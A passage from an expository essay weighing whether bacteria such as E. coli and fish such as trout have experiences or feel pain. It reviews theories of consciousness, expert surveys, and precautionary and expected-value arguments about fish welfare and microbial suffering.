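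1. Some organisms have experiences.
2. If the first cells had none, experience began at some later point in evolution.
3. Nobody can name that point or the mechanism that brought experience about.
4. So experience began with the first cells.

The third premise is largely true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Nobody can name the first animal that played, yet we do not conclude from this that the first cells played. Mallatt and Feinberg (2017) argue similarly in *Consciousness is not inherent in but emergent from life* that living things have many features their ancestors lacked, and that consciousness could be one of them.

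The dilemma is less persuasive because CBC faces one of its own, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge. On their theory, the first cells felt something, but the chemicals that formed them felt nothing. They expect research on the origin of life to explain the change. In a reply to commentators, Reber claims more modestly that CBC reduces the need for an "emergentist miracle" to a far simpler scale. Bacteria are easier to study than brains, but if Chalmers is right that explaining a function never explains why it comes with experience, experience is as hard to explain in a bacterium as in a bird.

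CBC requires feeling to have evolved only once, while those who attribute feelings to vertebrates, insects and octopuses usually suppose that it evolved separately in each group. This difference does not support CBC, because Sober's method of counting evolutionary changes works when two species share a trait that we can observe in both, and we know about experience only in people. A single origin anywhere on the line from the first cells to human beings would account for human experience, so counting changes cannot tell us how early feeling evolved.

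Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, offers a history in which feeling arises by steps. Todd Feinberg, a psychiatrist, distinguishes three stages:

- Single cells, which appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, sense their surroundings and respond, but do not feel.
- Animals with simple nervous systems appeared about 570 million years ago. Their living representatives include the worm *C. elegans* and amphioxus, a small fish-shaped relative of the vertebrates with perhaps 20,000 neurons. Feinberg calls them "presentient".
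- Animals with complex brains appeared 560 to 520 million years ago. They have roughly 100,000 neurons or more, many specialised types of neuron, and levels of processing that influence one another. Feinberg counts all vertebrates among them, including fish, and holds that they feel.

Feinberg compares feeling to other properties that appear only when parts work together. A lung can breathe, although none of its cells can do so alone. On this account, neurons likewise produce feeling only by working together, so animals that feel can evolve from an ancestor that did not.

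This answers the general charge that emergence is mysterious, but it is less successful on feeling, because physiologists can show how lung cells produce breathing and nobody can yet show how neurons produce pain. Feinberg replies that an objective description of a brain is not the same as being that brain, so we should not expect the description to convey the feeling. That may be true, but it does not explain why a brain of 100,000 neurons should feel anything. The boundaries between the stages come from anatomy and the fossil record, and no independent evidence shows that feeling began at the third stage.

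The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that what goes on inside an animal can be more or less experiential. If so, there may be no first conscious animal, just as there is no first tall one. Godfrey-Smith saw that experience might then extend, in some degree, to bacteria, and called this the biggest recurring uncertainty in writing his book *Metazoa*. He decided against it because, in what bacteria do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson replies that he has no trouble seeing it there, and recalls how the biologist Lynn Margulis's films of microbes changed his perception of life, but neither man's impression is evidence about whether bacteria feel anything.

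Reber and his co-authors have a stronger argument when they ask what neurons have that other cells lack. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, which considers whether a revived brain might suffer, calls cell consciousness the most speculative alternative it reviews. Yet it finds the reply "because it does not involve a neuron" not entirely convincing. That reply is weak if it refers to single neurons, since electrical signals are common in cells of all kinds. A better reply refers to how neurons are connected. When many fire together, they produce large-scale electrical activity, which changes as a person falls asleep and wakes.

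### The other cells in a human body

If every cell is conscious, so are the cells of a person's liver and skin. Mallatt and colleagues find this absurd, because damage to the brain diminishes a person's consciousness and the loss of other cells does not. Reber answers that the body's cells handed over some of their consciousness to the nervous system when it evolved, while keeping their own. He compares this with what people learn without noticing, which contributes to what they consciously do. Thompson is reminded of Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea without noticing the sound of each wave.

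This makes CBC consistent with the medical evidence, but if liver cells feel and the person never knows, nothing a person reports can count for or against feeling in liver cells. Robinson and colleagues repeat another objection, that the nervous system could not carry out so many unconscious processes if each neuron were conscious. The same reply applies, since a neuron could feel something while the person feels nothing. CBC survives these objections only by giving up people's reports, the one source of direct evidence about experience.

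### Sensing and feeling

Robinson and colleagues also criticise CBC for conflating cognition with consciousness. Cognition, in the broad sense both sides accept, is taking in, processing, storing and acting on information, whereas consciousness is having experiences. An organism could have cognition without consciousness, so even good evidence that bacteria learn and decide would not show that they feel. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, draw a similar distinction, attributing covert sensing to organisms without nerves and feelings to organisms with them.

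CBC's proponents deliberately treat "consciousness", "sentience" and "cognition" as loose synonyms in the 2023 paper, and regard their disagreement with scientists such as Damasio as one about labels. Reber, Baluska and Miller (2022), in *All living organisms are sentient*, describe the experiences of bacteria as "feelings as states of preference". If a state of preference is just whatever makes a cell go one way rather than another, then *E. coli* has feelings, but so does a compass needle. If the phrase means a preference that the cell experiences, the claim needs evidence beyond the cell's movements.

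The researchers who proposed CBC do not seem to have replied directly to Robinson and colleagues' 2024 paper. Nesin and Chandrankunnel, who defended CBC in 2025, answered the claim that bacteria make no choices but did not address the distinction between processing information and feeling.

Thompson makes the most careful attempt to get from life to feeling. He starts from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds together the reactions that build it. If the reactions stop, the cell falls apart, so some conditions are good for it and others bad in a way that nothing is good or bad for a pebble. An argument for feeling in all life could then go as follows:

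1. A living cell has to keep producing itself, and it adjusts what it does as conditions become better or worse for its survival.
2. So it responds to things as good or bad for it.
3. To respond in this way, it must feel attracted or repelled.
4. So every living cell feels.

Thompson accepts the first two steps but finds no adequate support for the third. He asks why an organism could not pursue what is good for it without feeling anything. An immune system and an ant colony arguably maintain themselves in a similar way, but few people think of either as a single feeling subject.

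The third step would have support if feeling explained something about bacteria that chemistry could not. As long as biologists can explain the behaviour without it, Thompson sees no compelling inference from behaviour to feeling. He also finds the case for limiting feeling to animals inconclusive. Some people argue that bacteria can steer without feeling because humans make many small adjustments of posture unconsciously. But humans are conscious, and their unconscious movements may depend on that, so these movements are a poor guide to bacteria, which are built quite differently.

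He also allows that scientists may assume that living things feel, and see whether the assumption leads to new models and experiments that increase our understanding. This is a reasonable test, and CBC has not done well on it so far. The experiments that explained chemotaxis did not depend on assuming that the cells felt anything.

### Norris's proposal

Norris, who proposed that bacteria have qualia, suggests a mechanism he calls competitive coherence. At any time only some of a cell's genes, proteins and other components are active, and together they make up its state. Two processes compete to determine the next state. In the Next process, the components active now favour certain components for the next state. In the Now process, the components already chosen for that state favour others that work well with them.

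He compares this with picking an amateur football team. Those who played this week are likely to play next week, because they are there to arrange shared transport, but the choice of goalkeeper also affects who else should play. In *E. coli*, a protein made in one state may switch on genes in the next, and newly made proteins may attach to each other and form a working structure. A cell that made proteins for heat and proteins for cold at the same time would lose to competitors, so evolution favours states whose proteins work together.

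Norris tested the idea with a computer program that had 100 elements, three of which were active at a time. Each element had two lists, one of the elements that had been active with it and one of those that had been active just after it. The program had to respond to the repeating inputs 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 with the outputs 100, 99, 99, 100, 98, so the correct response to a 2 or a 3 depended on what had come before. The program learned the task when the two processes competed for places, but could not learn it when Norris added their scores.

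This shows that competitive coherence can produce behaviour that depends on both history and circumstances. Norris separately proposes that reaching each state corresponds to a quale, a single felt quality. Norris does not claim that the program has qualia, and says that only systems associated with life exhibit competitive coherence. But the program had the competition and the patterns of connections, so if it felt nothing, those are not enough for experience, and Norris doesn't identify what else a bacterium has. The proposal also gives no way to tell which state would be unpleasant, so even if it were right, we would not know whether *E. coli* suffers in a repellent.

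In the strong version of the hypothesis, qualia help to bring the states about. Norris compares them with the magnetic fields that pull together two parallel wires carrying currents in the same direction. Just as the fields move the wires, qualia should make a cell behave differently from what we would predict from its chemistry. Nobody has reported such a difference, though biologists cannot yet predict everything a cell does. Norris also considers the possibility that qualia have important effects only at higher levels, such as an ecosystem or the whole planet.

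### "No place for consciousness"

Robinson and colleagues make a seemingly decisive case against consciousness in bacteria. They argue that a few molecular reactions, described by a fairly simple system of differential equations, account for how bacteria find their way, "leaving no place for consciousness or volitional decisions". The equation for methylation, for example, contains the activity of the kinase and the rates of two enzymes, but no term that appears to represent a feeling.

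The lack of a term for feeling in a set of equations does not by itself show that feeling is absent, because the same reasoning would imply that people feel nothing. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with four differential equations, none of which has a term for feeling. A complete set of equations for a human brain would be far longer, but it would still describe only ions, membranes and chemical messengers.

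A description of a system can omit something the system has. Equations for the motion of every molecule in a gas need not mention temperature, but the gas still has a temperature, because temperature is a matter of how the molecules move. If feeling is likewise a matter of how some physical systems work, equations for those systems may describe it without naming it. Someone who thinks that *E. coli* feels could say that the surge of phosphate on CheY is the feeling.

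The argument also treats consciousness and free choice together. Robinson and colleagues add that a bacterium makes no choice because its current state determines its decisions. The same may be true of people, and in any case pain doesn't require a choice, since a person strapped to a table can be in pain.

One way to repair the argument is to make it about evidence. The equations remove a reason for believing that *E. coli* feels, because they explain the behaviour that was supposed to require feeling. If we knew enough, we could also explain human behaviour without mentioning feeling, but we have another reason to believe that people feel, since each of us does. We have no such reason for *E. coli*. This version is sound, but it shows only that the case for feeling in *E. coli* fails, not that the cell feels nothing.

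A stronger way to repair the argument is to compare the equations with what distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing in people. Both kinds consist of neurons following biochemical rules, so the difference must lie in how the processing is organised. If we knew what the difference was, we could check whether *E. coli* has it, because the equations describe its steering system almost completely. A fish's brain is far too complicated for anyone to do this yet. But the argument now depends on a theory of what makes processing conscious, and there are several.

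The equations also describe only chemotaxis. *E. coli* has more than 300 proteins that regulate its genes, and no short set of equations describes the whole cell. Robinson and colleagues can fairly reply that most bacterial sensing pathways work independently, so there is little reason to expect the rest of the cell to contain something more like a mind.

### What the theories imply

Most of the leading theories of consciousness began as accounts of the human brain. Whether they imply that a trout is conscious often depends on whether one reads them as theories about a part of the brain or about what that part does. They also concern experience in general, so a "yes" in the table does not mean that the organism feels pain. The exceptions are CBC, which implies that every organism has good and bad feelings, and Feinberg's theory, which implies that all vertebrates do.

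| Theory | What experience requires | Trout | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace (Bernard Baars, Stanislas Dehaene) | Information has to enter a central network that makes it available across the brain | Open: no if the network must be in the cortex, possible if the pallium does the same job | No: CheY carries one signal to the motors and does not share information among many separate processes |
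| Higher-order theories | The brain has to represent its own perceptions | Doubtful: the mirror tests on wrasse are the nearest evidence, and they are disputed | No: methylation adjusts the receptors, but nothing in the cell uses it as information about its own sensing |
| Recurrent processing (Victor Lamme) | Later stages of sensory processing have to send extensive signals back to earlier ones | Open: depends on how extensive the loops in a fish's brain are | No on the usual reading: methylation is a feedback loop, but not one between stages of perception |
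| Integrated information (Giulio Tononi) | The parts have to affect one another so that the whole does more than the parts could separately | Yes, to an unknown degree | Probably yes, to a very small degree |
| Unlimited associative learning (Simona Ginsburg, Eva Jablonka) | Not a requirement but a sign: open-ended learning shows that experience is present | Probably yes: most vertebrates seem to have it | No verdict: the cell lacks the sign, which does not show that it lacks experience |
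| Midbrain theories (Björn Merker) | A single model of the body in its surroundings that guides action | Yes: the optic tectum is the counterpart of the structure Merker emphasises | No: the cell does not even register which side the repellent is on |
| Neurobiological emergentism (Todd Feinberg) | A complex nervous system with many interacting levels | Yes, like all vertebrates | No: it senses without feeling |
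| CBC | Life | Yes, and so does each of its cells | Yes |
| Panpsychism | Nothing special, because all matter has some experience | Its matter does, but the trout as a whole may or may not | The same |

Integrated information theory is the only widely discussed theory from human neuroscience that seems to imply bacteria are conscious. It uses a quantity called phi to measure how far a system is more than its parts. On some interpretations, anything with a phi above zero is conscious, which would include *E. coli* and perhaps a single protein. On a stricter reading, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. A neuron inside a brain might then have no experience of its own, while a free-living cell might have a little. This would avoid CBC's difficulty with liver cells only if liver cells belonged to a larger system with a higher phi.

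The theory is highly controversial, and in 2023, 124 scholars called it pseudoscience. Reber and his co-authors reject it because it implies that a shaken beaker of sand could be conscious, since the grains interact as they sort themselves by size. This is an odd objection from CBC's supporters, because it relies on the conviction that sand obviously feels nothing, and many people reject CBC out of the same conviction about bacteria.

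The theory of unlimited associative learning takes its method from research on the origin of life. Some biologists look for unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on endless variations, because only something alive could have it. Ginsburg and Jablonka likewise looked for an ability that only a conscious animal could have. They chose unlimited associative learning, in which an animal can link new combinations of stimuli, connect events across a gap in time, build chains of associations and revise what it has learned. Fish can do at least some of this. But according to Thompson, nobody has directly shown that such learning requires consciousness, and people can apparently do one part of it, learning from the trace of a past signal, while asleep.

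Panpsychism alone gives little reason to think a bacterium feels anything. Even if every electron has some experience, a rock made of electrons need not have any experience of its own. Panpsychists have to explain which collections of particles form a single subject. Thompson suggests that being a self-producing whole could mark the boundary, in which case a bacterium would be a subject and a rock would not. That amounts to adding biopsychism to panpsychism, and biopsychism needs its own support.

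Counting the theories in the table cannot settle the question, since several share assumptions and most started from the human cortex. But none of them makes experience more likely in *E. coli* than in a trout, and several include the trout while excluding the bacterium. So however someone divides their confidence among these theories, they should be at least as confident that a trout has experiences as that *E. coli* does, and in practice considerably more confident.

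### Evidence that would bear on cells

Useful evidence about bacteria would probably have to start with research on people. Neuroscientists would need to identify a mechanism that people need to have any experience at all, rather than one they need only to see, remember or report. The mechanism would have to stop working in dreamless sleep, in coma and under different anaesthetics, and keep working in dreams, when people have experiences but cannot respond. Restoring it should bring experience back. Researchers would then have to describe the mechanism by what it does, so they could look for it in an organism without neurons.

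If consciousness depends on feedback between large groups of neurons, *E. coli* lacks the mechanism, which would count against feeling in bacteria. If it depends on a feature that neurons share with other cells, such as an electrically excitable membrane, CBC would become much more plausible. The evidence favours the first possibility. In dreamless sleep, neurons stay alive and excitable and their filaments remain in place, yet people woken from it usually report nothing. So the parts that Baluška and colleagues propose are not enough to give a person experience, though CBC's defenders can again reply that the individual neurons were feeling something.

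Even if every person needs a particular mechanism to have experiences, other organisms might not. The case that they do would be stronger if the same mechanism appeared in animals whose brains evolved separately, such as crows and octopuses, wherever other evidence of experience was strong. Feinberg describes an early comparison in which researchers identified electrical signs of awareness in recordings of people and looked for them in other animals. They found the signs in rats, mice, monkeys, dolphins and crows. They also found some evidence of "possible awareness" in an electric fish, a cuttlefish and fruit flies, but considered it inconclusive. Better recordings could resolve the question for fish. Bacteria have no brain waves to record, so researchers would need to know what the signs indicate before they could look for an equivalent.

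Thompson points out that all such work is circular. To find out which organisms feel, we need a tested theory of consciousness, but to test a theory we have to assume something about which organisms feel. Starting with people, who can report their experiences, reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the theory becomes less certain with each step away from the human case, and bacteria are about as far from that case as living things can be.

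Behaviour alone cannot show whether a bacterium feels anything. Once biologists can predict its movements from its chemistry, they should expect the same movements either way, so watching more of them does not make feeling any more or less likely. The same would be true of a cleverer bacterium if its chemistry also explained its cleverness. If biologists could not explain it, the most likely reason would be a protein they had not yet found.

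Behaviour is better evidence of feeling in a trout than in *E. coli*, because the trout's nervous system shares its ancestry with ours. When a trout does something that people seem able to do only when they are aware, that is a reason to think the trout may be aware too. *E. coli* has no nervous system, so similar behaviour in the cell gives little support for feeling.

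## Expert opinion and how to act under uncertainty

People who catch, farm or regulate fish have to act before scientists agree on what fish feel, so many of them ask what experts believe. But no expert has observed a fish's feelings either, so expert opinion is mostly a summary of the evidence from nerves, brains and behaviour, mixed with the experts' own habits of judgement. That makes it weak evidence, and how weak depends on how it was collected.

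### A survey, a declaration and a divided team

Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 researchers who study animal behaviour, recruited through American graduate departments and Twitter. Forty-five were graduate students and 15 worked on fish. Fifty-three per cent thought that most or nearly all fish have emotions, compared with 98 per cent for primates and 78 per cent for birds. Participation was voluntary, so the sample probably contains too many people who were already interested in animal emotions.

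The 53 per cent of these researchers who attributed emotions to fish may not all think fish feel something, because the survey let respondents decide what "emotion" meant. Of the 81 respondents who wrote a definition, only 56 per cent mentioned experience, consciousness or anything similar. The others may have meant a state that drives behaviour, whether or not it is felt. A separate question was about consciousness but defined it as self-awareness, which an animal could lack and still feel pain. For each group of vertebrates, including fish, at least 39 per cent of respondents attributed self-awareness to most members.

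Respondents rated their confidence about emotions in fish at 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.5 for primates. When unsure about a group, they tended to answer that its members lacked emotions. One respondent, who said no other animals are conscious, explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." Among those who rated their confidence above 3, 81 per cent attributed emotions to most fish. They may have known more, or it may be easier to feel sure that an animal has emotions than that it has none.

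Ninety-one per cent of the respondents said that an animal does not need facial expressions to have emotions, but 51 per cent said that facial expressions had affected their answers. This probably lowered the figure for fish, whose faces hardly move in ways people can read.

*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), launched at New York University, claims strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds. It also claims "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates, including fish, and in many invertebrates, including insects. It calls ignoring a realistic possibility irresponsible in decisions that affect an animal. By January 2025, 536 scientists and philosophers had signed it, according to Birch, who helped to organise it.

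A list of signatures doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign. Birch mentions several prominent sceptics about animal consciousness, including the neuroscientists Joseph LeDoux and Hakwan Lau and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. The declaration's wording is also mild enough that someone who thought fish had a one in ten chance of being conscious could sign it, as could someone who was certain they were. It concerns experience in general, not pain specifically, and does not mention microbes.

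A third way to find out what experts think is to have people who disagree write a paper together, as Rey Planellas and colleagues did in their 2026 review of fish welfare. The seventeen authors' views on fish pain range "from strong scepticism to full embracement", but all agree that fish welfare is important. Some think researchers can study it without settling the question of pain, and others think the capacity to suffer is the reason it matters. The seventeen were not a random sample either, and most work in Europe, where welfare laws are relatively strong.

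### Probabilities

A few authors have published estimates of the probability that an animal is sentient. Bob Fischer's book on comparing welfare across species puts the probability that carp are sentient at 70 per cent. This figure depends on judgements about which traits indicate sentience and how much each should count. Unlike the chance of rain, nobody can check it against a record of past cases.

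This 70 per cent can't meaningfully be averaged with the roughly 40 per cent of researchers who thought that most fish are conscious, because the second number is a share of people, not a probability. If all 100 respondents had put the probability at 45 per cent and answered with their best guess, none would have said yes, whereas all of them would have at 55 per cent.

The probability that fish feel anything when they respond to harm is highly uncertain. Estimates of 10 per cent and 90 per cent would both be hard to refute, but some decisions do not require a more precise figure.

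### Precaution for fish

The argument for protecting fish compares two mistakes. If fish feel nothing and people protect them anyway, people bear some cost for no benefit to the fish. If fish feel pain and people ignore it, a very large number of animals suffer. In its simplest form, a protective measure is worth taking when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that fish feel pain, H is the value of the suffering the measure would prevent if they do, and C is its cost. Suppose that sparing a trout a painful death would be worth £10 if trout certainly felt pain, and that stunning it first costs 50p. Then stunning is worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability above 5 per cent. A sceptic at 10 per cent and an enthusiast at 90 per cent should both support it, though they would disagree about a measure costing £5.

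Scientists by tradition would rather miss a truth than assert a falsehood, so they stay silent until the evidence is secure. Birch thinks this balance is wrong when human treatment of animals depends on the answer, because silence can also do harm.

In a sceptical 2023 paper, Diggles and colleagues oppose using claims of fish pain to justify legislation. Their ten reasons include the dangers of the precautionary approach. The Global Seafood Alliance, a trade body, summarises the paper in *Study lists 10 reasons to be skeptical about sentience and pain*, which also lists unintended consequences, the arbitrary application of criteria and the dilution of the idea of welfare. If the law protects animals on weak evidence, protection may come to mean less for animals where the evidence is strong.

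The worry about unintended consequences is serious. More than 3 billion people get a substantial part of their animal protein and micronutrients from seafood, according to Rey Planellas and colleagues, and over 120 million depend on fisheries for a living. A badly designed rule could hurt many of these people, and it could even hurt fish. Some companies promote electrical equipment for stunning fish on board fishing vessels as humane, but nobody has shown that it makes the fish unconscious. It may only stop them moving, which would hide their pain if they feel any.

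These are good reasons to test a measure before requiring it, but they don't justify doing nothing, because inaction also has consequences and the sceptics accept that fish welfare matters. They want laws to rely on things such as health and survival, which sometimes support the same measures as concern about suffering would. *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare* cites an experiment on trout that had been exercised to exhaustion. Twelve hours later, 88 per cent of those kept in water were alive, compared with 62 per cent of those held in air for 30 seconds and 28 per cent of those held in air for a minute. An angler who plans to release a trout therefore has reason to keep it in the water whether or not it can suffer.

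### Ten minutes of suffocation

Fish are often killed by being left in air. Schuck-Paim and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this causes a rainbow trout about ten minutes of moderate to intense pain (range roughly two to twenty-two). They used the Welfare Footprint Framework, which splits an experience into stages, estimates how long each lasts, and divides that time among grades of pain intensity according to the evidence. According to the 2026 review of stunning, users of the framework concluded from seven lines of evidence that the first stage, when the fish leaves the water, is probably "disabling" or "excruciating", the two highest grades.

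The estimate of ten minutes of pain assumes that fish feel pain. The evidence behind it, such as violent movement and disturbed blood chemistry, may show how badly suffocation affects a trout's body, but a trout that felt nothing could show the same signs. The expected duration of pain is therefore ten minutes multiplied by the probability that trout feel pain, which gives seven minutes if that probability is 70 per cent and one minute if it is 10 per cent.

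The grades of intensity are also hard to apply to fish, because people know what "excruciating" means from their own pain and the reports of others. Even if trout feel pain, nobody knows whether their worst pain is as bad as a person's worst or more like a bruise. The estimate is most useful for comparing methods of killing the same species, because an error in the assumed intensity would affect the figures for both methods.

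### Multiplying by the number of microbes

The formula for precaution becomes troublesome when H is enormous. Tomasik works out an example for bacteria in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He first multiplies the number of insects by the chance that they feel, the chance that their feelings deserve a weight comparable to a person's, and the weight those feelings would then get. He then does the same for bacteria, with probabilities chosen to be very low.

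| | Insects | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Number alive | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Chance that they feel | 0.4 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance that they deserve comparable weight, if so | 0.5 | 10⁻² |
| Weight of one in that case (a person = 1) | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| The three factors multiplied | 0.02 | 10⁻¹² |
| **Total, in people** | **2 × 10¹⁶** | **5 × 10¹⁸** |

There are about 10¹⁰ people. In the table's calculation, insects together count for two million times as much as people, and bacteria count for 250 times as much as insects, even though the calculation assumes only a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that a bacterium feels anything. Adding the other animals, which the table leaves out, would not solve the problem, because the method allows a tiny probability to determine the result if the number of organisms is large enough.

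Bacteria far outnumber insects even on a more cautious count. Most bacteria live deep under the ground or the sea floor, where they may divide only once in a thousand years or more, and some surveys suggest there are far fewer of them than people thought. If we count only those in soil and the open ocean, there are about 3.8 × 10²⁹, still 19 times the number of insects.

The best argument for putting the chance that a bacterium feels as high as 10⁻⁸ starts from beliefs most people already hold. We believe that other people suffer because they resemble us, and we extend this to dogs, then perhaps to fish and insects, by accepting less and less resemblance. No fact determines where to stop. Someone unsure where to draw the line should give some credence to a generous standard on which detecting a threat and reacting to it is enough for suffering, and single cells meet that standard. So the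 chance that microbes suffer may be small, but it should not be astronomically small.

The argument is right that there is no obvious stopping point, but it treats the generous standard as just a looser version of the ordinary one, even though there is evidence against the generous standard. After an injury cuts a person's spinal cord off from the brain, the cord still detects threats and reacts to them, but the person reports feeling nothing. Anyone who trusts that report has a reason to think that detecting and reacting are not enough for feeling. This should lower the probability for bacteria a good deal, but it doesn't settle whether the right figure is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻²⁰, and the conclusion depends on that. With Tomasik's other figures, bacteria and insects would come out equal if the probability for bacteria were 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

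### The choice of unit

Tomasik no longer accepts the sum, because the answer can change with the unit. His reason comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one with twice as much money as the other. You pick one. The other seems equally likely to hold double or half your amount, so on average it should hold 1.25 times as much (half of 2 plus half of 0.5), and you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should also swap if you had picked the other envelope.

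Something similar happens with moral weights. Suppose you give a 1 per cent chance to the view that a bacterium's distress matters as much as a mouse's, and a 99 per cent chance to the view that it matters 10⁻⁴⁰ times as much.

- Measured in mice, a bacterium is worth on average about 0.01 of a mouse, so all the bacteria on Earth are worth 5 × 10²⁸ mice.
- Measured in bacteria, a mouse is worth on average about 10⁴⁰ bacteria, so all the bacteria on Earth are worth less than a billionth of one mouse.

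Both calculations use the same opinions, but the small chance of equality dominates the first average and the large chance of inequality dominates the second.

Tomasik notes that this objection applies to uncertainty about how much a feeling matters, not to uncertainty about facts. If a bacterium either has a pain of a definite strength or has none, it is legitimate to multiply the probability of pain by the number of bacteria. One could also argue that human pain is the natural unit, because it is the only kind people know directly, and using that unit makes the total large again. But this requires an estimate of how strong a bacterium's pain would be compared with a person's, and there is no evidence on which to base one.

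Tomasik proposes treating consciousness as a matter of degree rather than asking for a yes-or-no answer on whether bacteria are sentient. On this view, concern for an organism should shrink as its processing becomes simpler but never reach zero. Tomasik gives bacteria a tiny weight, and would let vast numbers of them be born and die to prevent one mosquito from being born and dying.

This is more sensible than the original sum, but it still depends on the numbers. There are about five trillion bacteria for every insect, so insects matter more in total only if one insect matters more than five trillion bacteria. Tomasik thinks an insect matters more than a lump of bacteria of the same size, but admits that this is far from obvious. The 2016 note at the head of the essay suggests that many disagreements about consciousness are ethical, not factual. If so, no experiment could establish how much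 weight to give an insect or a bacterium.

### Doubts about suffering in very simple systems

Vinding gives a reason to lower the probability that bacteria suffer. In animals, suffering depends on particular genes and nerve structures, and faults in them can abolish it. If suffering were common in simple systems, we would expect to find it linked to a much wider range of structures. Vinding compares suffering with wanting to go to a Taylor Swift concert in order to tell one's Instagram followers. Nobody is undecided about whether bacteria want this, because we know how much a mind needs to have such a desire. Vinding concedes that suffering is a much less specific state, but it may still need more machinery than we notice when we are in pain.

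The comparison is helpful but limited, because wanting to impress followers requires the idea of a follower, whereas nobody knows which ideas or abilities pain requires. Also, a gene that people need to feel pain may only help carry the signal, as SCN9A does, so we can learn little from its complexity about what suffering requires.

Vinding also questions what follows if the probability of bacterial suffering is not negligible. One may hold that no number of tiny discomforts adds up to one case of extreme suffering, in which case the number of bacteria is irrelevant. There are also opposing wagers. Campaigning for bacteria might take attention from animals that certainly suffer, or make people dismiss concern about suffering as absurd. These possibilities are speculative, but so is suffering in bacteria, and a fair calculation has to include both.

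### Precaution without a test or a remedy

Precaution makes sense for fish partly because people know how to reduce the pain fish may feel. If trout feel pain, stunning them properly before slaughter, keeping them out of water for less time and handling them less will very probably reduce it. Further experiments could also strengthen or weaken the evidence that fish feel pain, and laws could be revised to match.

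Nobody knows what observation would show that *E. coli* suffers, or which of its states would be the bad ones. Tomasik's practical suggestions illustrate the difficulty. Killing the bacteria on one's skin may be a mistake, because other bacteria will later eat the food they leave, so more die in the end. Burning dead plants instead of letting them rot would mean that fewer bacteria live and die, but this is an improvement only if their lives are mostly bad. If bacteria mostly enjoy growing and dividing, burning the plants prevents an enormous amount of pleasure.

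Multiplying by the number of bacteria, about 5 × 10³⁰, raises the stakes in both directions, so it gives no reason to choose one action over another without some idea of which is better. The harm to people from trying to protect bacteria is often certain. A doctor who withheld antibiotics for the sake of the bacteria would let a patient die for a benefit that nobody can describe.

The New York declaration asks people to consider a "realistic possibility" of consciousness, and a possibility is not yet realistic in that sense if the only argument for it is that no one can rule it out. Consciousness in microbes would become a realistic possibility if research on people identified what makes processing conscious and biologists then found it in a cell. Funding that research is the one precaution that makes sense for microbes now, and it would be worthwhile even if no microbe has ever felt anything,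 because it would also help to settle whether fish do.
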